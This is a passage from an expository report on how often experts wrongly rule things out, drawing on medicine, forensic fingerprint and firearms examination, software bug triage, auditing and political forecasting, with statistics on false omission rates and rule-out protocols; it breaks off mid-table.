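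In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) studied emergency doctors at a Swiss hospital who rated the difficulty of each diagnosis from 1 to 5, either straight after admitting the patient or at the end of the shift. Of 515 patients, 52 (10.1%) later received a diagnosis that showed the first one to be wrong or incomplete. The odds of such a change were 1.42 times as high with each extra point of difficulty, so they would be about four times as high at the highest rating as at the lowest. If 5% of the diagnoses rated easiest changed, about 18% of those rated hardest would.

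The link is fragile. It was statistically significant only after Ackfeld and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as whether a specialist had seen the patient, and it lost significance when they reduced the five-point scale to two categories. Five of the 44 doctors supplied half the cases. The researchers call the finding exploratory. Their study included only patients admitted to a ward, so it can't show whether doctors had doubts about the people they wrongly sent home.

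Patients seen by a specialist had 70% lower odds of having their diagnosis changed. Specialists may have made fewer mistakes, but Ackfeld and colleagues point out that ward doctors may also be less willing to challenge a specialist's opinion. If so, a specialist's wrong "no" could go uncorrected for longer than a junior doctor's, however unsure the specialist was at the time.

### Too little trust in a negative test

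When researchers ask for probabilities, doctors often trust a "no" too little. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them residents, for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). They estimated the chance of disease in four common situations, before a test and after each possible result. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

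| Disease and test | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median estimate | After a negative test: evidence | After a negative test: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 10–19% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | Under 0.05% | 5% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 0.43–2.5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 0–0.11% | 5% |

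For pneumonia, most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the X-ray, which were much too high. They lowered those estimates by about the right amount after a negative result. A negative X-ray should divide the odds of pneumonia by about three, so someone who starts at 80%, or odds of four to one, should end at about 57%. The median answer was 50%. A negative mammogram should divide the odds of breast cancer by between four and 20, but the typical practitioner didn't lower the estimate at all.

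The practitioners were cautious even when a "no" could not be wrong. For an imaginary test that detects every case, the chance of disease after a negative result is zero, but their median estimate was 5%.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same tendency among 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Results from older studies are more mixed. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* describes one study in which 56% of participants raised their estimate after a negative result, and another in which estimates after a negative result were correct.

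### Why both findings can be true

In both studies, doctors gave too high a number to whichever diagnosis they were considering. Meyer and colleagues asked doctors to rate a diagnosis they had thought of themselves, while Morgan and colleagues asked about a disease that the researchers had named. Overconfidence in one's own diagnosis is therefore consistent with excessive doubt about a negative test.

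Suppose a family doctor thinks a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle. When asked how likely a strain is, she says 80%, but the true figure is 50%. When asked about heart disease, she says 10%, but the true figure is 2%. The first error makes it seem safer than it is to stop looking for other causes, while the second makes it seem riskier than it is to rule out heart disease. This is an interpretation, since none of these studies asked the same doctors both questions about the same patients.

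The practitioners' probability estimates may also be a poor measure of their doubt. One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". A doctor who writes "5%" to mean "very unlikely" will overestimate the chance of breast cancer after a normal mammogram a hundredfold without being especially worried. But some of the doubt was strong enough to affect treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative X-ray.

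If this interpretation is right, the wording of the question matters. A cardiologist asked to estimate the chance of heart disease has to consider it, and she doesn't have to commit to another diagnosis that she might be overconfident about. She will therefore probably be more cautious than a doctor asked to name the illness. The greater danger is a disease that nobody asks about. A doctor who settles on a strained muscle without thinking of the heart has in effect ruled out heart disease, but she has no doubt to report because she never consciously made that judgment.

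### Confidence outside one's own field

An expert who rules something out in another field needs to know how much she doesn't know. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, suggests that this is hard because doctors need the same knowledge to judge their confidence in a diagnosis as to make it.

The medical students in the 2005 experiment seem to be an exception, since they doubted about 93% of their wrong answers, but they also doubted about 85% of all their answers. They may have known that they were beginners. A senior cardiologist giving an opinion on a possible stroke may not feel the same doubt.

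Feeling knowledgeable can lead people to claim knowledge that nobody could have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), people who rated their financial knowledge highly were more likely to say they knew invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) summarises an experiment from the same paper which suggests that feeling expert is a cause. People who took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more expert, then claimed more familiarity with nonexistent places than people who took a hard one.

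People who felt expert in biology overclaimed specifically in biology, so these results don't show that expertise in one field inflates confidence in another. In a 2024 follow-up, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that true experts claimed less false knowledge, while people who merely considered themselves experts claimed more. A cardiologist is therefore most at risk in fields she thinks she knows but doesn't. Neurology could be one of them if she remembers it from medical school and has heard colleagues discuss it for years.

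The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Ballantyne argues that experts need both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it before they hold confident opinions on its questions. He doesn't object to their investigating questions outside their own field. By this standard, a cardiologist may wonder whether a patient has had a stroke, but she shouldn't confidently rule it out unless she has learned the relevant neurology.

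"Not my field" judgments can also involve some trespassing. Ballantyne describes "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether a patient's breathlessness comes from his heart or his lungs looks like one. A cardiologist who says "it's not the heart" may be relying partly on her beliefs about lung disease, and she could be less reliable about this patient than about one whose symptoms involve only the heart.

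Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on an economics blog, objects that Ballantyne relies on anecdotes and asks who gets to set a field's boundaries. The objection to anecdotes is fair, because a few famous failures can't show how often outsiders are wrong. The question about boundaries also matters in medicine. Emergency doctors who had trained in assessing dizzy patients ruled out strokes about as well as neurologists, so reserving that judgment for neurologists would have excluded competent people.

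Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders often have enough skill and evidence to form a view, but argue that they must also know when to defer and to whom. For example, an emergency doctor who can perform the eye examination should also recognise when she needs a neurologist.

Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, advise experts who realise they are trespassing on another field to lower their confidence or learn that field. But an expert who doesn't realise she is trespassing has no reason to do either. *What’s wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that an account of trespassing must also cover people who don't acknowledge that they are doing it. These people are harder cases for an "I'm not sure" option, because using it depends on an expert's sense of her own limits.

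A disclaimer may not be enough either. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses who testify outside their field still trespass if they merely add that they are not speaking as experts. The same could be said of a cardiologist who tells a patient, "I'm no neurologist, but this isn't a stroke." The patient may remember only that it isn't a stroke.

### What "I'm not sure" would catch

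The cardiologist in the first example cleared 910 patients, ten of them wrongly. If she doubted her right and wrong verdicts as often as the faculty internists did theirs, she would say "I'm not sure" about 422 of the 910, including seven of the ten with heart disease. Of the 488 she still cleared, about 0.5% would have heart disease, compared with 1.1% before. If her doubts were only as informative as those of the residents who wanted extra resources, she would have to say "I'm not sure" about roughly 538 patients to include the same seven, and 0.9% of those she still cleared would have heart disease.

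These figures are based on rates from difficult written cases in which doctors tried to identify the illness. Most patients in a chest pain clinic are probably easier to diagnose, so she would flag fewer of them, but she might also catch fewer of her mistakes.

The British records of undiagnosed chest pain suggest that doctors often express doubt when they can leave the question open. If a missing diagnosis meant "I'm not sure", they were unsure about 96% of the heart attack patients they might otherwise have wrongly cleared, but also about three quarters of all the patients they didn't diagnose with angina. Doubts this common are of little use unless someone has the capacity to follow them up.

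The remaining errors feel like ordinary correct answers. A doctor who mistakes a heart attack without chest pain for indigestion has a common explanation that seems to fit, so she has little reason to hesitate. An outsider who uses the eye examination on an unsuitable patient may be just as sure of the result. An "I'm not sure" option therefore probably works better for cases that look strange than for atypical cases that look familiar.

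## What do error rates in other professions show?

Forensic examiners can answer "I'm not sure" and often do, but they still sometimes rule out the true source. In tests with known answers, fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded 5% to 7.5% of matching prints, and firearms examiners wrongly eliminated 2% to 3% of matching bullets and cartridge cases. Both groups declared false matches less often. Researchers have measured negative judgments less directly in software, auditing and political forecasting, but evidence from these fields helps explain why error rates differ. The rates seem to depend largely on whether anyone notices a wrong "no" and who suffers the consequences.

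### Fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, which is often smudged or partial, with a clearer print from a known person. If the mark is good enough to use, she can call the pair an identification (the same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. She is trained to make this comparison, so an exclusion is closer to a cardiologist's judgment that a case is "not cardiac" than to a cardiologist's judgment that it is "not a stroke".

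In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The pairs were hard, and those from different fingers came from searching an FBI database of 58 million people for the most similar prints. The examiners made false identifications in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers (0.15%) and wrong exclusions in 450 comparisons of the same finger (7.5%). The rate of wrong exclusions was about 50 times the rate of false identifications.

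Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% made at least one wrong exclusion. Most examiners (65%) said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded a print after their training.

Many of the prints that examiners most often excluded by mistake were the equivalent of atypical presentations. The skin had twisted or slid, so the ridges seemed to flow in a different pattern. But the errors affected half of the image pairs, not just a few bad images. Examiners' ratings of difficulty predicted their accuracy well, but they had rated 13 of the 450 wrong exclusions "very easy" or "obvious".

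Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, repeated the test with 156 examiners and prints from the FBI's newer and larger database. Wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of all responses to matching pairs, and false identifications made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs. Those percentages include marks that the examiner rejected as unusable. Without these, which the 2011 figures also leave out, the rates are 5.0% for wrong exclusions and 0.24% for false identifications. The fall in wrong exclusions from 7.5% in 2011 may not mean that examiners have improved, since both the prints and the participants were different.

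*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 2,830 responses to matching pairs and 11,394 to non-matching pairs, so the examiners made about 119 wrong exclusions and 7,950 correct ones. By this estimate, about 1.5% of their exclusions were wrong (the false omission rate).

That figure depends on the share of pairs in the test that matched, which was 20%. If half the pairs had matched, 5.7% of exclusions would have been wrong, and if nine in ten had matched, 35% would have been. A share that high is plausible when the police already have strong evidence against a suspect and send his prints for comparison. An exclusion is then much less reliable than one from a database search, where most candidates are innocent. A wrong exclusion can also do more damage, because the police may stop investigating the culprit.

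A second examiner would catch most of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.85% of the time, compared with 7.5% for one. In the 2025 test, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions and none of the false identifications. Examiners are more likely to repeat their own mistakes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that 72 examiners, retested on the same prints about seven months later, repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. Most of these errors did not recur, which suggests that many were lapses or close calls rather than a lasting inability to see the match.

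The professional guidelines in force in 2011 required a second examiner to verify identifications but made verifying exclusions optional. Many laboratories skipped it, partly because there are so many exclusions.

Palm prints show the same imbalance. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a test in which 226 examiners wrongly excluded 9.5% of matching palm prints and wrongly identified 0.7% of non-matching ones as matches.

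### Guns and the "inconclusive" answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Some features, such as the size and shape of a part, come from the gun's design and are common to every gun of that model. Others are tiny accidental scratches that may be unique to one gun. If the design features differ, the examiner can eliminate the gun. If only the scratches differ, eliminating it is harder to justify, because a gun's scratches change with use. Some laboratories forbid examiners from eliminating a gun based on scratches alone.

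The largest recent test came from the FBI's laboratory. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 examiners a total of 8,640 comparisons, split evenly between bullets and cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to leave poor marks. About a third of the comparisons were true matches.

The examiners wrongly eliminated the gun in 41 of 1,405 matching bullet comparisons (2.9%) and 25 of 1,420 matching cartridge case comparisons (1.8%). They made false identifications in 0.7% of non-matching bullet comparisons and 0.9% of non-matching cartridge case comparisons.

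Monson and colleagues stress that a relatively small group of examiners made most of the errors. About 80% of examiners made none with bullets, and 79% made none with cartridge cases. But only six made errors with both, so 64 of the 173 (37%) made at least one error. The examiners did differ in how often they reached definite conclusions, but a clean record on this test is weak evidence about any one of them, because each saw only about eight matching bullet sets. If all examiners had the same 2.9% miss rate, about 21% would make at least one wrong elimination in eight attempts. In the study, 16% did. At the same miss rate, about 87% would make at least one over 69 matching pairs, the average in the 2011 fingerprint test.

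A bigger problem is how to count inconclusive answers. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 20% of matching bullet comparisons and 65% of non-matching ones. The table uses the study's counts to show how much the error rates change under three ways of treating these answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets: wrong eliminations | Bullets: false identifications | Cartridge cases: wrong eliminations | Cartridge cases: false identifications |
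|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include in the total, but not as errors | 2.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Leave out altogether | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Count as errors | 23% | 66% | 26% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues use the method in the first row. They argue that an inconclusive answer can't be false, because it makes no claim about the source, and that it protects against bad identifications. An examiner who doesn't have enough detail to decide should say so rather than guess.

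Critics reply that this method makes examiners look better than they are. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, raised this objection to a study of handwriting examiners, who wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive answers leaves 3,166 decisions and raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka argues that keeping those answers in the total in effect counts them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, respond that they treat inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong, since these answers don't add to the rate of correct decisions either. Hicklin and colleagues had also reported the 3.6% rate that Kukucka prefers.

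Excluding inconclusive answers from the total makes little difference for handwriting. For bullets, it nearly triples the rate of false identifications, because examiners left most of the non-matching pairs undecided. Wrong eliminations of bullets also go from four times as common as false identifications to less than twice as common.

The second row is more relevant to someone who has just heard a definite answer. The third row overstates the error rate, since some damaged bullets can't support a conclusion, but it measures how often the examination failed to give the right answer.

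In this test, an inconclusive answer was evidence against a match. A third of the bullet comparisons were true matches, but only 13% of those that examiners called inconclusive were. A jury that treated an inconclusive answer as neutral would have overlooked evidence in the defendant's favour.

Examiners may also behave differently at work than in studies. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2024) cites evidence that they answer "inconclusive" far more often in studies than in real cases. If they give definite answers at work to hard comparisons that they would call inconclusive in a study, their real error rates could be higher than any of these studies suggest.

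### Why wrong eliminations get less attention

Cuellar argues mainly that research on firearms has concentrated on false identifications and neglected wrong eliminations. Of 28 validation studies, only 45% reported both error rates. Another 20% reported errors without separating the two kinds, and the rest reported no errors. A major 2016 report by the US president's science advisers tabulated the false identifications from several firearms studies but not the wrong eliminations.

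The focus on firearms examiners' false identifications is partly moral, because courts have long held that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. But an examiner who ruled out every gun would never make a false identification, so the false identification rate means little without the miss rate, the share of true matches that examiners miss.

Eliminations may rest on faulty reasoning, although many people also think they are common sense because anyone can see that two bullets have different grooves. Cuellar points out that about a third of the eliminations in the FBI study were reportedly based on differences in design features, even though every comparison involved guns of the same make and model. Many of those eliminations were presumably correct, but for the wrong reason. An error rate can't reveal this kind of mistake, which might produce wrong answers in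 other cases.

Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, found a high rate of wrong exclusions when the same gun had fired two different types of ammunition. Error rates varied so much between guns, ammunition and examiners that the researchers advise against quoting any overall rate.

A wrong elimination can even help convict an innocent person. Suppose the police have three suspects, each with the same model of gun, and believe that one of the guns fired a bullet. If an examiner eliminates two of the guns and reaches no conclusion about the third, people could easily conclude that the third gun fired it.

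The FBI study's figures show how weak this conclusion can be. If the third gun is the source, the examiner must make two correct eliminations (34% each) and then an inconclusive call on a true match (20%), which has a probability of about 2.3%. If the first gun is the source, she must eliminate it wrongly (2.9%), eliminate the second correctly (34%) and find the third inconclusive (65%), which has a probability of about 0.65%. The probability is the same if the second gun is the source. If the guns were equally likely initially, there is still a 36% chance that the bullet came from one of the two she eliminated.

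That calculation assumes that the police were right to limit the search to three guns. If there was initially a 10% chance that the bullet came from another gun of the same model, the chance that it came from the third gun drops to about 38%. The figures also assume that the comparisons are independent and as hard as those in the study, so easier cases would give better results. Whatever the exact numbers, reasoning by elimination fails if any elimination is wrong or the list is incomplete, and the examiner usually can't check the list. Cuellar therefore recommends that examiners warn investigators not to treat the last remaining gun as identified.

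### Faults in somebody else's component

An engineer who says that a fault is not in her component is judging her own field. She then usually has to pass the problem on, which means guessing about components she knows less well. Debugging is also a proposed use of AI oversight by elimination, so it would be useful to know how often engineers get this wrong.

Software developers often pass bug reports to one another. In *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann studied 445,000 bug reports from the large open-source projects Eclipse and Mozilla. Among the reports that developers had fixed and verified, 44% in Eclipse and 37% in Mozilla had gone to more than one developer. Each transfer took 50 days on average. One common reason for a transfer was that the faulty code belonged to somebody else.

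These percentages don't measure how often developers were wrong to say a bug wasn't theirs. If the next developer fixes the bug, the first one was probably right to pass it on, and whoever sent it to her made the mistake. Some transfers weren't judgments about the bug. In *Bug Tossing Graphs*, a reply to the researchers, Eclipse developer Oberhuber (2009) suggested that many transfers came from developers who had retired and given up all their bugs at once.

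When a developer wrongly decides that a bug belongs to someone else, the report should sometimes come back. Guo and Zimmermann (2011), in *Not My Bug!*, looked for such loops in the bug reports for Windows Vista. Bugs whose reports began by going from one person to another and straight back were 16% more likely than average to be fixed. Engineers explained that the second person had often supplied missing information. Bugs whose reports ended with a loop were less likely to be fixed, and the loop usually meant that people were arguing over whether to fix the bug or that nobody wanted it. A returned report is therefore poor evidence that the first developer was wrong to pass it on.

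Guo and Zimmermann also asked Microsoft staff what share of transfers did harm. The 118 answers averaged 17.6%, with a median of 10%. These are impressions from people who make such transfers themselves, but they suggest that most transfers are reasonable. One engineer complained that colleagues investigate "just enough to convince themselves it isn't their problem" before passing a bug on. Others described teams that played "bug pong" with faults on the border between two components.

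Cloud computing has better data, because companies record which team finally resolved each failure. In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) studied nine months of incidents involving the team that runs the physical network in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On a typical day, 35% of the incidents that reached this team had causes elsewhere. Incidents sent first to the wrong team took ten times as long to resolve on average, though some were probably harder to begin with.

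In one case, customers had trouble connecting to an address. The load-balancing team and the server networking team each checked their own systems and correctly found them healthy. The physical network team then found that a switch had restarted and triggered a known bug. In another case, engineers ruled out the storage system, the network, the load balancer and Microsoft's firewalls before discovering that the customer had misconfigured his own firewall. Of 200 rerouted incidents that Gao and colleagues examined closely, 28 were caused by the customer. If every team denied responsibility for one of these 28, every team was right, and it would have been a mistake to assume that one of them must be at fault.

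Gao and colleagues proposed giving each team a "Scout", a program that uses the team's own monitoring data to predict whether the team is responsible for an incident. The Scout they built for the physical network team missed 2.3% of that team's incidents, compared with 8.1% for the existing process, in which people used past experience, written procedures and another program's recommendations. It also raised fewer false alarms. The exact rates are uncertain because the wrong team was sometimes recorded as having solved the problem.

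The Scout's misses seem rather like a doctor's. Most often the fault had been brief, so the network seemed healthy by the time the program checked it. In other cases, no monitoring system recorded the relevant symptom. The program was also less accurate when new kinds of incident appeared, and in a few weeks over two years its accuracy fell as low as 50%.

Each of the program's answers came with a confidence score and a warning not to rely on answers scored below 0.8. The engineers didn't read the warning, and complained about mistakes in answers scored around 0.5. An expert's "I'm not sure" may also fail as a warning if the people who receive it notice only the negative judgment.

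### Auditors and forecasters outside their field

An auditor who approves a set of accounts is in effect saying that they contain no serious error. Large audit firms organise their staff by industry, so researchers can directly test how well specialists detect errors outside their own industry. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) planted errors in audit files and asked specialists, both senior auditors and the managers who normally check their work, to review files from inside and outside their own industry. They then formed teams on paper by combining the errors that a senior and a manager had each found alone.

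In their own industry, audit seniors found more mechanical errors, such as figures that don't agree, and managers found more conceptual ones, such as an unsound conclusion. The auditors missed more errors outside their industry.

This is some of the clearest evidence that specialists overlook more outside their own field, because the researchers knew where every error was. But, like the experiment with patients who had two illnesses, it shows what specialists overlook rather than what they wrongly rule out. Planted errors are also more common than real ones. If auditors, like radiologists, miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they will miss a larger share in everyday work.

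Findings from political forecasting are different. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The forecasters estimated the chances of outcomes such as a government keeping power, both for regions they specialised in and for regions they did not.

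When these experts called an outcome impossible or nearly impossible, it happened about 15% of the time. This false omission rate is very high for such a confident claim, though lower than chance. Most questions had three possible outcomes, so someone who ruled one out at random would have been wrong about a third of the time.

In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts' predictions were about as accurate outside their specialty as inside it. Experts who relied on one big idea to explain events did especially badly on long-range predictions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story around the idea.

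### Why the professions differ

The table compares the conditions under which each profession says "no".

| Profession | Is the question inside the expert's field? | Does a wrong "no" come to light? | What discourages a wrong "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examiners | Yes | Seldom, unless a second examiner checks | Little, since the profession worries more about false identifications |
| Firearms examiners | Yes | Seldom | Rules that make elimination hard to justify |
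| Software engineers | Yes for "not ours", no for whose it is | Often, because the fault remains | The problem may come back, but passing it on saves work |
| Auditors | Yes in their own industry, no in others | Sometimes, at a manager's review or after a scandal | Damage to the firm's reputation, and lawsuits |
| Political forecasters | Both | Yes, but often years later | Little, since few people keep score |

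*Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines thought false positives were rarer than false negatives, because their disciplines try harder to avoid them. This caution explains why fingerprint examiners make so few false identifications. It doesn't explain their many wrong exclusions, since an examiner who is afraid of a false identification could just as safely answer "inconclusive".

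The more likely explanation is that a fingerprint examiner risks little by excluding. An exclusion needs less detail than an identification, colleagues seldom check it, and if it is wrong she will probably never hear. Firearms examiners work under rules that make elimination harder. In the 2025 test, fingerprint examiners excluded 84% of non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 5.0% of matching ones, leaving out marks they judged unusable. Firearms examiners wrongly eliminated fewer matching bullets, 2.9%, but they also eliminated only 34% of non-matching ones. The rules can't explain the whole gap, because bullets and fingerprints are different materials, but the figures are what we would expect if firearms examiners need stronger evidence before saying "no".

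Feedback probably matters too. If a network engineer wrongly says a fault is "not ours", the fault keeps causing trouble, and the incident may return within hours. If a fingerprint examiner wrongly excludes a suspect, the case may go unsolved, but this also happens after correct exclusions, so it doesn't reveal the error. Forecasters eventually learn whether an event occurred, but one who called it impossible can say that it nearly didn't happen or that nobody could have foreseen it. No study has varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so its effect is hard to separate from that of incentives.

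The contrast between auditors and forecasters suggests that experts can lose outside their field only the advantage they had within it. Auditors can learn an industry's accounting rules and typical errors, so specialists have an advantage there and lose some of it in other industries. Political events offer fewer reliable patterns, and Tetlock's specialists had little advantage to lose. Medicine probably resembles auditing more than forecasting in this respect. A small gap between specialists and outsiders can therefore mean that the outsiders are good or that the specialists are poor, and only their error rates can show which.

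## What makes an expert's "no" more trustworthy?

The simplest way to make an expert's "no" safer is to give it less often. In a study of suspected blood clots in the lung, a fixed checklist missed 4% of clots and doctors' own judgment missed 29%, but the checklist cleared only a quarter of patients, while doctors' judgment cleared two thirds. New evidence, such as a blood test or a specialist's second reading, can catch errors while preserving more of the correct all-clears. Adding more experts of the same kind helps least with atypical cases, because those experts tend to make the same mistake as the first.

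### Building a rule to a target

A rule-out procedure replaces an expert's private threshold with a published one. Gilje, Mohammad and colleagues (2024), in *A Single High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T Strategy for Ruling Out Myocardial Infarction*, built such a procedure around troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. They started with 24,973 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain, of whom 1,668 (6.7%) had a heart attack or died within 30 days. For each cut-off from 5 to 14 nanograms per litre, they calculated what share of the patients below it had one of these events. They chose 9, the highest cut-off at which that share was no more than 0.5%.

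| Troponin on arrival | Patients cleared | Events missed | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 35.8% | 14 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Below 6 | 43.9% | 26 | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Below 9 | 59.7% | 63 | 3.8% | 0.42% |

The 0.5% target is a false omission rate, the share of cleared patients who are wrongly cleared. Gilje and colleagues argue that this is what a doctor wants to know about the patient in front of her, but it is an average over everyone the rule clears, and some of those patients are at higher risk. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 9 clears another 5,958 patients and misses another 49 events, so about 0.8% of these extra patients are wrongly cleared. The rule still meets the target overall, but only because patients with the lowest readings have a low enough risk to offset this group.

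A rule can by chance fit the patients it was derived from, so researchers have to test it on others. Among 132,021 patients in Stockholm and Gothenburg, the cut-off of 9 cleared 66.5% of patients and missed 4.2% of events, and its false omission rate was again 0.4%. It did worse in two groups. Among patients in the original data who had already had a heart attack, 1.4% of those cleared were cleared wrongly. In a third, smaller sample, the figure was 1.5% when staff took the blood within three hours of the first symptoms and 0.2% when they took it later, because troponin takes time to rise.

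These figures may overstate the test's accuracy. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin levels, so a patient with a low reading is less likely to receive the diagnosis that would count as an error by the test.

It's also unclear how well the rule works for atypical cases. A heart attack that feels like indigestion still releases troponin, so the test can catch one that a doctor's impression would miss, if she thinks to order it. But everyone in the study had chest pain, which about a third of heart attack patients don't have. We therefore can't infer from the 0.4% how safe a low reading is in a 75-year-old woman who only feels sick.

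### Safe in one clinic, unsafe in another

The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC), a checklist for lung clots, show how much a rule depends on the base rate. Doctors can use PERC to rule out a clot without a blood test or scan if the patient meets eight conditions. The patient must be under 50, with a pulse below 100 and blood oxygen above 94%, and must not be coughing blood or taking oestrogen. They must also have no swollen leg, no previous clot, and no recent surgery or injury. According to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, the rule rests on a calculation that testing does more harm than good when the chance of a clot is below 1.8%. In the original study, 1.4% of the patients who met all eight conditions had a clot.

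Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, combined the records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies. Among people who came to an emergency department on their own, about 7% had a clot, as did 1.1% of those cleared by PERC. Among patients whom another doctor had referred for a suspected clot, about 20% had one, as did 6.0% of those cleared by PERC.

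The checklist missed a smaller share of clots in the second group (2.4%) than in the first (4.3%). According to the formula for the false omission rate, a rise in the base rate from 7% to 20% would by itself increase the false omission rate from about 1.4% to 4.6%. (The pooled estimates don't fit the formula exactly because Geersing and colleagues modelled each rate separately.) The checklist also cleared a smaller share of the healthy patients in the second group, which further increased the proportion of all-clears that were wrong.

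None of the tested rules was safe enough for patients already in hospital or a nursing home, by the standard that thrombosis researchers propose for diagnostic studies. But wrong "no"s can't be avoided entirely. Even after a normal CT scan, doctors diagnose a clot in about 1.2% of patients within three months.

A rule's miss rate can change from place to place too. Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction*, describe a Scottish troponin procedure that missed about 2% of heart attacks and cardiac deaths in the population it was designed for. In two American studies it missed 6% to 10%. Heart attacks were rarer in the American samples, which should have made each "no" safer, yet the share of "no" results that were wrong (the false omission rate) rose from under 0.5% to about 1.1%. One of the American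 studies used a different troponin test, which may explain part of its result. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a published rule will work on its own patients.

### Are rules better than doctors?

In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) looked for studies that tested a prediction rule and doctors' judgment on the same patients. The two had similar false omission rates (the share of patients judged not to have a condition who did have it) in 36 of 46 comparisons. The rule had a lower rate in two and a higher rate in eight. No rule both had a lower false omission rate than the doctors and cleared more patients.

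One of the two successes was the PERC study mentioned above, which had 8,138 patients. About 69 of every 1,000 patients had a clot. Doctors rated 20 of these 69 as low risk, while the checklist cleared only three. But the checklist also cleared about 430 fewer people per 1,000, so about 25 more patients were sent for tests for each extra clot it caught.

This gain seems to come entirely from a stricter threshold. The statistic *d′*, which measures how well a person or test separates the sick from the healthy, is 1.05 for the doctors and 1.08 for the checklist. A doctor who was as cautious as PERC would have done about as well. The comparison is also a little unfair to the doctors, because "low risk" meant they put the chance of a clot below 15%, and few of them would send a patient with a 14% risk home untested.

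Fixed rules may still have an advantage that these studies don't measure. A radiologist's threshold rises when cancers are rare, and a tired doctor on a full ward has reasons to turn a patient away. A written cut-off stays the same in both situations. But a rule can only help if somebody suspects the disease and applies the rule to the right patients, so rules are most useful for routine cases, where the disease is easy to suspect.

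### Two readers who each miss 10%

A second expert may notice a disease that the first missed. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, and the hospital follows up any scan that either finds suspicious. If their errors are independent, the second will miss 10% of the cancers that the first missed, so together they will miss 1% of all cancers.

The two radiologists' errors won't be independent if some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cancers are typical and each radiologist misses 2.5% of them, while the other 200 are atypical and each radiologist misses 40%. Each still misses 100 cancers, or 10%. Together they miss an average of 0.5 typical cancers (2.5% of 2.5% of 800) and 32 atypical ones (40% of 40% of 200). That is 3.25% of all cancers, over three times the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent. The second radiologist catches nearly all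 the typical cancers that the first missed, but only 60% of the atypical ones.

Real experts fall between complete independence and complete overlap. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies. Two of them appear in the table, alongside the 2011 fingerprint test described earlier. The third column is the square of the second.

| Task | Miss rate, one reader | Two readers, if errors were independent | Two readers, actual |
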